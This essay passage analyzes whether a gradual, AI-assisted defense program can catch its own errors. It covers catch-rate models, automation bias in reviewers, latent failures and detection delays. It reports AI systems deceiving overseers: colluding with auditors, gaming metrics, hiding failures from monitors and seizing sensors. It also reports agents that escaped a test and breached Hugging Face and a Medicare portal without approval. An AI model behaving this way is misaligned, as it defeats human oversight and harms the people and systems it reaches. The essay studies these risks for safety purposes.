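Yudkowsky's definition sets no limit on the number of steps, but it can mislead people who apply it to one step at a time. In a program of twenty steps that would together make the world safe, perhaps no single step would count as pivotal, and a strict reader might reject all of them. The opposite mistake is to accept every step that helps a little without asking whether the steps would be enough together. Raemon thought many vaguely helpful plans would not get the world out of danger even in combination. People can avoid both mistakes by applying the test to the whole program.

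### How many errors people have to catch

Simple arithmetic shows how much the gradual route depends on catching errors. Suppose a program needs twenty steps, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious error. The catch rate is the share of these errors that people notice and put right before they do irreparable harm. Suppose also that any error they don't catch is fatal to the whole program, and that errors in different steps are independent. Write n for the number of steps, e for the chance of an error in each, and c for the catch rate. The chance that the program succeeds is

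(1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

Suppose a program has twenty steps, each with a 5 percent chance of a fatal error. If no errors are caught, the program has about a 36 percent chance of success (0.95^20). If 90 percent are caught, the chance of a fatal error in each step falls to 0.5 percent, and the program's chance of success rises to about 90 percent.

Now compare this with a decisive act that succeeds 80 percent of the time, after whatever checks its developers can do beforehand. The twenty steps are the better choice only if people catch more than about 78 percent of serious errors. The figures are all invented, and the break-even catch rate depends heavily on them:

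| Chance of a serious error in each step | If the act succeeds 50% of the time | If the act succeeds 80% of the time | If the act succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No catching needed | 45% | 74% |
| 5% | 32% | 78% | 89% |
| 10% | 66% | 89% | 95% |

Yudkowsky would probably think an 80 percent chance of success is far too optimistic for the act, since he expected even his preferred plan to fail. If the act's chance were 50 percent, the steps would have a much easier standard to meet. But he would presumably be pessimistic about the steps too, and doubling their error rate raises the standard again.

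A catch rate of 78 percent is more demanding than it may sound, because catching an error requires several things to go right in turn. Suppose people notice 95 percent of serious errors, notice 90 percent of those in time, and can undo or repair 90 percent of what they notice in time. The catch rate is then 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 77 percent. The program would succeed about 79 percent of the time, slightly less often than the act, even though people did well at every stage. If the share noticed in time fell from 90 to 50 percent, the catch rate would drop to 43 percent and the chance of success to 56 percent.

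Making the steps smaller doesn't help much in itself. A program of one hundred steps, each with a 1 percent chance of error, succeeds 37 percent of the time if no errors are caught and 90 percent of the time if nine in ten are caught. These rates are almost the same as for the program of twenty steps. Smaller steps help if they make errors easier to find or repair, or if they reduce the total risk. They do harm if each step adds a fixed risk, such as a mistake in connecting it to the rest.

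The model leaves out the danger from rogue AI during the program, a danger that counts against a slow program. It overstates the risk from uncaught errors by treating them all as fatal, when some would do only limited damage. But it also assumes that people can correct an error without introducing a new one, and that twenty successful steps would make the world safe.

Its most serious omission is that checkers may share the blind spots of whatever they check. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of serious errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same error only 4 percent of the time. If people can repair everything the reviewers find, the catch rate and the program's chance of success are both 96 percent. If the reviewers always miss the same errors, the second reviewer and any others like it add nothing, the catch rate stays at 80 percent, and the program succeeds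 82 percent of the time. If no available reviewer can detect 30 percent of the serious errors, the catch rate can't exceed 70 percent, and the program can't succeed more than 74 percent of the time.

CrowdStrike's checking software missed the fault in the file because it was built on the same mistaken assumption. Drexler's plan relies on AI systems that compete to find problems in one another's proposals. Competition gives them a reason to look hard, but it doesn't give them different knowledge. If their developers trained them on much the same data, the systems might all overlook the same flaw, and the people they advise might have no other way of finding it.

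Shared blind spots also make the catch rate hard to measure. A program's managers can count the errors that reviewers found, but not the ones that everyone missed. They could plant errors and see how many the reviewers catch, but they can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. A hostile AI among the services could choose mistakes that it expected the reviewers to miss, so the catch rate against it could be far below the rate the managers measured on planted errors.

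## What human approval of each step can and cannot catch

If AI services that check one another can all miss the same flaw, the human who approves the step matters a lot. That person would help catch more flaws by judging independently, but would add almost nothing by just going along with the AI.

In the earlier example, a service watches data centers for rogue AI and cuts their power when it finds any. An AI system might propose connecting it to forty more data centers. The official in charge would see the proposal, its cost and schedule, and a forecast of its effects, such as how many attacks the service would stop and how often a false alarm would cut power to a healthy data center. Other AI systems would criticize the proposal. One might point out that six of the forty hold hospital records and have no backup power. The official could then approve the step, refuse it, or ask for a better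 version.

In his 2019 report, Drexler suggests ways for AI to make such proposals easier to judge. In medical research, for example, AI systems could describe a plan by its likely consequences for people. Models that predict what people would object to could direct a reviewer's limited attention to the parts that matter most. He admits that these models may miss unintended effects that nobody could predict. Likewise, if the forecast leaves out the hospitals and no critic mentions them, the official will probably see nothing to object to.

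### Oversight outside the research loop

Drexler argues that human oversight need not slow down AI research, and he distinguishes participation from guidance and monitoring. People who participate do some of the work themselves, so the AI systems may have to wait for them. Those who guide the research set its goals and assess its results. Those who monitor it watch what the systems produce and what resources they use, so that they can intervene if something looks wrong. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the fast loop in which AI systems develop better AI.

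This argument covers only basic research, such as work on better training methods. Drexler sets aside applications that act on the world, and expects many of them to need extensive human involvement. A new defense is such an application, so waiting for approval would probably slow it down. He thinks people will usually have time to choose a strategy carefully. If rushed, they could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and make a "quick, gut choice". But someone choosing that quickly is unlikely to find an error in any of the options, so safety would depend on the systems that produced them.

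### Good advice and appealing advice

Drexler also considers how to keep AI advisers from manipulating the people they advise. If developers train an adviser to bring about good results, it earns more reward when people accept its advice, so it may learn to play down the drawbacks and risks. He proposes training it to give advice that would produce good results if people followed it, with no reward for persuading them.

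For example, an adviser can propose plan A, worth 80, or plan B, worth 60. Refusing both is worth 0. Officials would accept plan A only half the time because it has an obvious drawback, but they would accept plan B 90 percent of the time.

- If developers score the adviser on what actually happens, it can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 from plan A and 0.9 × 60 = 54 from plan B, so it proposes the worse plan. It could do better still by hiding plan A's drawback. If officials then accepted plan A 90 percent of the time, its expected score would be 72.
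- If developers score it on what would happen if officials accepted, it compares 80 with 60 and proposes plan A. Hiding the drawback gains it nothing, because the chance of acceptance no longer affects its score.

The adviser could also offer several options with different benefits, drawbacks and risks, and leave the choice to the officials. It could still make honest mistakes, since its forecasts would be only as good as its abilities.

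Drexler warns that competition could bring the manipulation back. If developers succeed when their systems' advice is in demand, the most popular advisers may be seductive rather than useful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. This is a problem for his later scheme, in which AI models compete to propose plans and people choose among them. If developers keep the models whose plans people choose, they select for appeal, even if they trained each model to ignore appeal. They could instead select models by how well the plans turned out, but that takes longer and works only for plans that somebody tried.

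### When proposals outnumber reviewers

Even honest proposals need reviewers with time to read them, and software companies already have too few. Developers propose changes to a program through "pull requests", which colleagues can review before anyone merges them into the main version. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He, Shyam Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

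The company's total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

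There was no obvious damage. He and his colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 percent. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change decreased slightly.

A flat revert rate may mean that the code was as sound as before, perhaps because the AI reviewers caught what humans no longer looked for, or that the code got worse and developers missed more of the faults. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, and people who check less may notice less. Imagine that 40 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and developers find and revert half of them. If faulty changes double to 80 and developers find only a quarter, they still revert 20 in every 1,000, but the number of undiscovered faults triples from 20 to 60. The merge rate is ambiguous too, since lenient reviewers can merge the same share of worse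 proposals.

He and colleagues also looked for a surge of bug fixes in the two weeks after developers merged AI-written changes, and found no clear sign of one. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out some harm. Reviewers don't seem to have approved AI-written code carelessly. It drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merging than similar changes by the same developer in the same month. Humans seem to have done a smaller share of the reviewing because there was so much more to review.

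This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools, but others report similar strain. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. It also cites one company, StrongDM, that tells its AI agents that humans must not review the code. The evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects at 224 organizations, where humans reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may have caused it.

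Officials who approve defenses would presumably be more careful than a software company, which can usually fix a bad change later. They could also limit how many steps they approve each month. But Drexler's plan divides the work into many incremental tasks, and AI services could propose these much faster than officials can read them. Officials who feared an attack would be tempted to approve more steps while reading them less carefully. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much humans review and how closely, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that humans no longer look at. A stabilization program could adopt these rules.

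### When reviewers defer to the machine

Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to question the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An official might approve a harmful step because an AI recommended it, or overlook a danger because none of the AI critics mentioned it.

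*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of how bad AI advice affects doctors, conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three cases. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

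Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in half of the cases scored 73.3 percent. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment, and probably about twice that on the cases with errors. Part of it may come from good advice helping the first group rather than errors harming the second, since the trial doesn't show how well the physicians would have done without advice.

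Other experiments give very different estimates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumor cells made up more than 25 percent of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent. The rate for wrong advice alone must have been higher, because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right. The experts corrected a mistake after right advice in 29 assessments, so these changes of mind did slightly more harm than good.

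The experts in that study had committed to an answer first, which may have protected them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, even physicians, deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. An official could likewise write down a first judgment of a proposed step before reading the AI's recommendation.

Deference may be a greater danger in a long program, because the AI has time to earn trust, and an official who has approved ten good steps in a row may trust the eleventh too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3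 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists dropped from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

Giving reasons for a recommendation doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When the advice included a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without one. But physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35 percent of the time when it included a citation, compared with 92 percent when it didn't. The citations seem to have made both correct and incorrect advice more convincing, although the questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways.

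*Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when checking its answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. What AI critics should tell an official therefore depends partly on what the official can easily check. An official can call six data centers to check that they have no backup power. It is much harder to check that a detector would recognize 99 percent of rogue AI systems, however well the AI explains its reasoning.

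### When nobody approves the sum

Officials could judge each step correctly on its own and still end up with a bad program. *The tyranny of small decisions*, by the economist Alfred Kahn (1966), describes a similar problem in markets, which he noticed when Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. The trains ran in all weather, but in good weather many travelers preferred to drive, fly or take the bus. The railway earned too little to continue, so the town lost its only reliable transport in bad weather. Each traveler had made a sensible choice about one trip, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to give up the railway. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reproduces Kahn's conclusion that consumers can lose out because each of their choices is so limited in scope.

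Travelers in Ithaca could not vote on the railway as a whole, but an office that approves defenses can look at all of them together. It can still make the mistake Kahn described if it compares each new step only with the situation just before it. If each new service added a 0.5 percent chance per year of accidentally cutting off power to hospitals, and officials accepted any new risk below 1 percent, they would approve twenty such services one after another. If the risks were independent, the combined risk would be nearly 10 percent a year, which the same officials would have refused at the start.

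The services may also affect one another. Twenty services form 190 pairs, none of which officials examine if they review each service separately. One service might disconnect any computer that stops sending status reports, while another turns off status reports during an attack to free up the network. Each could pass its own review, but together they might disconnect the computers that defenders need most.

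### AI critics and reviews of the whole program

AI critics could examine far more than human reviewers can, including all 190 pairs. They might also help humans review better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three AI models of different families. The physicians who saw these scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

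This is encouraging, although the trial doesn't show which of the two aids helped. The researchers also chose the errors themselves, and the three models might be worse at spotting the kinds of errors they tend to make too.

It is less clear how much humans add to a good AI reviewer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another randomized trial from 2026, in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But physicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. If the same were true of approving defenses, officials would add little to the average decision. They might still catch a rare, disastrous error, particularly if a hostile AI had hidden it from the other systems. These trials are weak evidence about that case because they didn't involve an AI trying to mislead people.

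The developers in *Level Up!* said AI review improved quality and speed. Some use it to decide which parts of a change deserve their attention, much as Drexler suggested. The risk is that nobody looks at a part the AI wrongly ranks as unimportant. Officials could reduce this risk by fully reviewing some steps themselves, chosen at random, which would also help them maintain their reviewing skills.

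Checking individual steps more thoroughly would not solve Kahn's problem. The teaching site Living Economics summarizes his remedy as letting people choose between whole bundles, such as a transport system built around cars and one with better railways. Similarly, the officials in a stabilization program could judge the entire program once a year as though it were a single new proposal, comparing it with the world before it began and with at least one alternative. They would then see a combined risk of 10 percent instead of the half a percent added by one more step.

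The people approving a program with thousands of steps could not read all of it, so they would depend on AI summaries and could defer to these as easily as to any other advice. They could ask several teams to prepare summaries separately, using different AI systems, and look closely wherever the summaries disagree. They would still miss any fault that had not yet caused visible problems, and they might find others only after people already depended on the faulty services.

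## How long mistakes can stay hidden

A fault that reviewers miss may still come to light later. Whether that helps depends on timing, because people have to discover the fault and repair it before the harm becomes irreparable. Write d for the time between taking a step and discovering its mistake (the error latency), r for the time the repair takes, and h for the time between taking the step and the point after which nobody can repair the harm. People can correct the mistake only if

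d + r < h

Suppose a program takes a new step every three months, and a mistake in one step goes unnoticed for two years. By then, people have built eight more steps on top of it. Repairing the faulty step takes a month, reworking each later step takes another month, and the harm becomes irreparable 30 months after the mistake. People could repair the faulty step alone by month 25, but reworking the other eight would take them until month 33, which is too late. If the program took a step only every six months, they would have four later steps to rework and would finish by month 29.

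Twenty steps take about ten years instead of five, which leaves more time for a rogue AI to attack.

A good recent record isn't strong evidence of safety either. If every mistake takes two years to show, the eight steps taken in the last two years are always too new to judge. If each has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious error, there is about a 34 percent chance that at least one of them does.

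### Active and latent failures

*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) distinguishes active failures, which do harm at once, from latent failures, which can stay hidden for a long time because they do no harm until they combine with something else. Active failures are usually made by operators, such as pilots and control room staff. Latent failures tend to come from people far from the controls, such as designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff.

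In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Leaving the doors open was an active failure. But the crew was also too small and overworked, and managers were pressing it to keep a tight schedule. The ship was floating nose-down because the dock was unsuitable for it and the tide was unusually high. Most of these problems existed before that voyage, and the ferry had sailed safely despite them.

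Reason also cites an industry analysis that identified 387 root causes of 180 significant events at nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984. People were responsible for at least 92 percent of these causes, but operators started only about 8 percent. Most of the rest came from maintenance or managers' decisions.

The CrowdStrike fault was latent in this sense from February to July 2024.

Reason thinks complicated systems collect more latent failures, and that extra layers of defense protect against single failures but make it harder for operators to see what is going on. Suppose one AI service fails to recognize a rogue AI and another stops it. Unless somebody records the first service's failure, people may go on trusting that service for years, and find out only when the second one fails too. Kulveit's comparison with nuclear plants, which engineers protect with many layers, leaves out this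 drawback.

Reason advises looking for latent failures directly, since nobody can foresee every event that might trigger one. He admits that his theory would be little use if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. He is encouraged by studies of air traffic control, an electricity company and two nuclear aircraft carriers. These organizations do dangerous work under pressure with almost no catastrophic failures. But their staff do that work every day, which gives them constant practice and many chances to notice problems, while people who defend against rogue AI might go years between serious attacks.

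### Three faults that lasted for years

In 1928 chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were neither poisonous nor flammable, to replace refrigerator coolants that were often one or the other. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. American satellites had measured the low values too, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, and a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066.

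The error latency was 46 years counting to the warning, or 57 counting to the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. People could still correct the mistake because the damage built up slowly and the ozone layer can recover, so a long delay is not always fatal. The original safety tests missed the new danger that CFCs introduced because they checked only for the dangers of the old coolants.

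Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Its developers released the faulty version in March 2012, and the public learned of the flaw in April 2014. In the meantime, attackers could have read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory, usually without leaving a trace. A corrected version was ready at once, but website owners also had to replace their keys because they couldn't tell whether anyone had stolen them.

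Attackers also learned of the flaw from the announcement. Within days, someone used it to take about 900 taxpayers' social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. Discovering a flaw in a defense can therefore shorten h, the time left before irreparable harm, perhaps leaving defenders much less time for repairs.

Sometimes people notice a fault early but can't convince whoever is in charge. Britain's Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 1999, and branch managers soon reported shortfalls that they couldn't explain. The Post Office insisted that the system was reliable. Courts convicted hundreds of branch managers of offenses such as theft and false accounting before the High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. Reason calls this kind of reaction denial, in which an organization punishes the people who report a problem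 or disputes what they saw. A stabilization program therefore has to measure error latency up to the point when somebody with the power to correct the mistake accepts that it exists.

### Why defenses hide their errors

A defense can fail by acting when it shouldn't or by not acting when it should, and people find out about these two failures at very different speeds. If the service that watches data centers cuts power to a hospital by mistake, the hospital will complain within minutes. If the service can't recognize some kind of rogue AI, people may not find out until there is a catastrophe. In that case d is at least as long as h, and people can't repair the defense in time however fast they work.

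This also affects which mistakes people correct. Officials who hear about every false alarm but almost no misses will be tempted to make the service less sensitive. The complaints will stop, but the service may let more attacks through. Reason describes a similar imbalance in industry, where managers get quick, clear feedback about production, but feedback about safety is intermittent and often misleading until there is a serious accident.

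Repelling a few attacks is weak evidence that a defense works. If it fails against each attack with probability p, and the attacks are independent, then it repels n attacks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians can look for the p that makes such a run only 5 percent likely:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five attacks, all repelled, the upper bound on the failure rate is 45 percent at 95 percent confidence. A defense that fails that often would still repel five attacks in a row about one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, but five successes aren't enough to tell. For a large number of attacks n, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

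| Attacks repelled, with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

With two serious attacks a year, defenders would need 150 years without a failure to show that their failure rate is below about 1 percent. Even that rate may be too high if a single failure could kill millions of people.

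Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if future attacks resemble past ones. Attackers who expect to lose may wait, so defenders may repel mostly weak attacks. Defenders also count only the attacks they notice. They may have repelled five and never seen a sixth that succeeded.

Corrections also make a defense's record harder to interpret. If engineers update a detector every three months, its successes before the latest update are only partial evidence about the current version. People who keep improving a defense may never have a long record for any one version.

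### Staging the attacks in advance

Drexler would have AI systems attack proposed defenses in simulation before anyone builds them. AI services could simulate 300 attacks long before enemies launched 300 real ones, and engineers could rerun them after every update. Favoring the simulated attackers, as he suggests, also gives some protection against errors in the simulation. If a defense can stop simulated drones that fly twice as fast as any real drone could, it doesn't matter much if the designers slightly misjudged the speed of real ones.

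A margin of this kind helps when the designers have underestimated a threat they know about, but it may not help with one they haven't imagined. Making the simulated drones faster, for example, won't reveal that an attacker could bribe the technicians who maintain the sensors.

Suppose, for example, that the simulations include the methods behind 95 percent of real attacks, and that the defense fails against 1 percent of those attacks and all of the remaining 5 percent. About 6 percent of attacks will succeed if attackers keep choosing their methods as before, but an attacker who discovers a method the simulations left out can use it every time.

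Drexler's standard for a thorough search is that the designs cover nearly everything an attacker could ever build. Meeting it would close most gaps in the physical technology, but it is unclear how the contestants would know they had met it. A red team that stops finding new attacks may have found them all or may have run out of ideas. It is also likely to be harder to simulate how people, institutions and other AI systems would respond than to simulate machines.

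Mathematical proof can sometimes replace testing. Drexler points out that practical operating systems with provable security guarantees already exist. People don't have to wait for an attack to learn whether a proof holds. But a proof covers only what its authors specified and relies on assumptions about everything else. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that could let one program read another's data. Some of the affected designs were more than twenty years old. A proof that assumed the processor kept programs apart would not have revealed the problem.

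Simulations and proofs test a defense's design, but many of the failures in Reason's nuclear data came from maintenance. To find those, people have to test the defense after installing it, which can also be dangerous. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 happened during a test whose plan required the operators to switch off the emergency cooling system. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked a company that hosts AI models. A red team strong enough to realistically test a defense against superhuman AI would itself need strong containment.

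Drexler argues more broadly for optimism because small failures usually come before large ones. Small aircraft crashed before large ones did, and developers will meet many surprises in weaker AI systems before they build the strongest. They track unexpected failures closely, so by then they will know far more about their systems than anyone does now. He adds that change could be faster than ever before if existing hardware is enough for broadly superhuman AI. His argument also assumes that people will recognize the small failures and that the large ones will have similar causes.

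### When good results hide the failure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how this could go wrong. Developers train AI by trial and error, which works best for goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it is easier to train an AI to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. At first, lowering that number involves preventing crime. Later, more effective ways of lowering it may include hiding failures, suppressing complaints and giving citizens a false sense of security.

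For a while people can fix this by choosing better measures. Christiano expects the system to become too complicated for that. People will then need AI to choose the measures, and that AI will have measurable targets of its own. People may be getting richer and may honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, so he thinks there may never be a clear moment when everyone agrees that something is.

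The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence. Such a system has good reason to be helpful while people can still replace it, so it would pass the same tests as a trustworthy one. That reason disappears once people depend on automation so much that they couldn't recover from a widespread failure. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then set off a series of failures in many systems at once.

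Christiano also says that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may get no warning from medium-sized ones. This is a serious problem for Drexler's argument. Officials in a gradual program might correct every mistake they see and conclude that correction works, while the mistakes they can't see remain.

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), also by Christiano, tells this story in more detail. AI runs factories, investments and military planning, and people increasingly judge it by results because they can't follow its reasoning. In one early failure, a factory's AI colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In another, during a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt its communications so that everything looks fine from outside.

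People respond sensibly by penalizing the AI systems whenever a later investigation reveals a fraud, checking the auditors, and adding satellites and hundreds of cameras. But they can penalize only the frauds they discover, so the AI systems learn to avoid discovery as well as fraud. Eventually machines build most of the sensors, and people can't understand the factories even when they take them apart. In the end the machines seize or disable the sensors, which keep showing that nothing is wrong, and people die or lose all control.

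A stabilization program would face the same danger if it judged its defenses by the number of incidents they reported. Zero reports could mean that the defenses worked or that they had stopped reporting failures. Adding more sensors of the same kind might not help if the same AI systems designed and maintained them all.

Christiano doesn't present these stories as forecasts. In the 2021 story, alignment is harder than he expects, society copes better than he expects and the result is worse than he expects, and he placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The story centers on roughly three years of very rapid change. He thinks slower change would be much less frightening because people would have more time to solve the problems. Later that year, in an interview for AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, he guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20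 percent worse in expectation.

He also doubts that a real society would be so competent. AI systems might commit fraud and theft openly long before they could hide it. That would at least shorten the error latency, but he can imagine the mechanisms for correcting such crimes breaking down.

Drexler's approach offers two further replies. The first is that AI services that do bounded tasks, built from parts that people understand, have less room to pursue influence. Christiano agrees that avoiding systems trained only on their final results may help, but he thinks influence-seeking could also arise in an economy of many interacting AI systems. The second is that competing systems could expose one another. In the 2021 story people try this, but the sceptical auditors always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand, so people can't tell real warnings from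 false ones.

Much therefore depends on whether people can still inspect what matters without relying on the systems they suspect. An official can visit a data center and see whether the backup generator runs. If a defense uses machines that no human understands, people may have no such check. A stabilization program could refuse to deploy such defenses, but might then have to accept weaker ones.

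### Detection times in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long it takes to discover real mistakes by AI agents. In both, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into other organizations' computers without anyone's approval. The agents were not part of a stabilization program.

One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Agents attacked it from July 11 to 13, and it disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI began investigating its own systems on July 19 and realized on July 20 that its agents were responsible. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the models had apparently been loose online for several days before anyone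 intervened.

The other victim was Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents the government released to parliament. Early on June 19 Australian time (June 18 in the United States), an agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of its agents' past runs. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, and nobody there noticed the email until the next afternoon.

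| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | July 11–13 | June 19 |
| OpenAI knew that its agents had done it | July 20 | By August 12 |
| The victim knew of a possible breach | By July 16 | September 11 |
| The public knew of the breach | July 16 | September 24 |

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticized OpenAI for taking so long to tell the government about the breach. He also said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

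In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach, then waited at least 29 more before telling Services Australia. Better monitoring could shorten the first delay, but it wouldn't make a company disclose what it found. Disclosure matters because whoever discovers a mistake often can't repair it. OpenAI could stop its agents, but only Services Australia could fix the portal, so the error latency for that repair was 84 days. The agency confirmed the vulnerability four days later.

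Hugging Face learned of its breach much sooner because it detected the attack itself. OpenAI has since promised to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause work automatically if it remains unresolved, according to CyberScoop. This should speed up the response, but the 30 minutes begin only once the problem is detected.

A program with steps three months apart could have coped with either delay, since at most one more step would have followed before the victim knew. This is mildly encouraging for the gradual route, but both figures come from mistakes that people eventually found. An average of known detection times leaves out mistakes that are still hidden. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it had kept records of its agents' past runs and searched them. The table would not include a similar breach that left no record or that nobody thought to look for.

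## Why a working defense is hard to withdraw

Even when people find a fault in time, they may be unable to withdraw the defense, because it may still stop most attacks and a great deal may depend on it by then. In the earlier example, if a government could withdraw a flawed system at a total loss of 20, the expected value of switching it on was 52. If growing dependence raised that loss to 60, the expected value would fall to 36. At a loss of 100 it would fall to 20, the same as for a system the government could never switch off.

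Any of several things can make a defense program harder to reverse than to advance. People may build other systems that depend on it, or lose the skills it replaced. The institution that runs it may refuse to give up its powers, and the attackers it holds back may grow stronger.

### Other systems come to depend on it

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. People arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but everyone also gains from choosing what earlier people chose. Suppose B's supporters initially value it 10 points above A, and each adopter adds one point to a technology's value. If enough of A's supporters happen to arrive early that A gets more than 10 adopters ahead, everyone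 who arrives afterward will choose A, including B's supporters.

Arthur concluded that an economy can become locked into an inferior technology this way, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not get it out. He noted in an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that the overall result can be inefficient even if every individual chooses rationally, as Kahn's railway travelers did.

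Railways are a standard example. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, explains that a railway benefits more from a track gauge (the distance between the rails) if more of its connecting railways use it.

Defenses that share information could have the same property. Imagine that fifty governments use the same service to detect rogue AI. Each government gets a value of 10 from the service itself, plus 1 for every other government that shares its alerts, for a total of 59. Then a better service becomes available, worth 30 plus the same 1 for every other government using it. A government that switches alone would drop from 59 to 30, so none of them will do it, although each would get 79 if they all switched together.

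People can solve this kind of problem if they coordinate. In 1886, after months of preparation, railways in the American South converted more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days so that their trains could run on the northern network. But they stopped the trains during the conversion. Governments could hardly switch off their defenses for two days, so they would probably have to run the old and new services together for a while and pay for both.

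### People forget how to do without it

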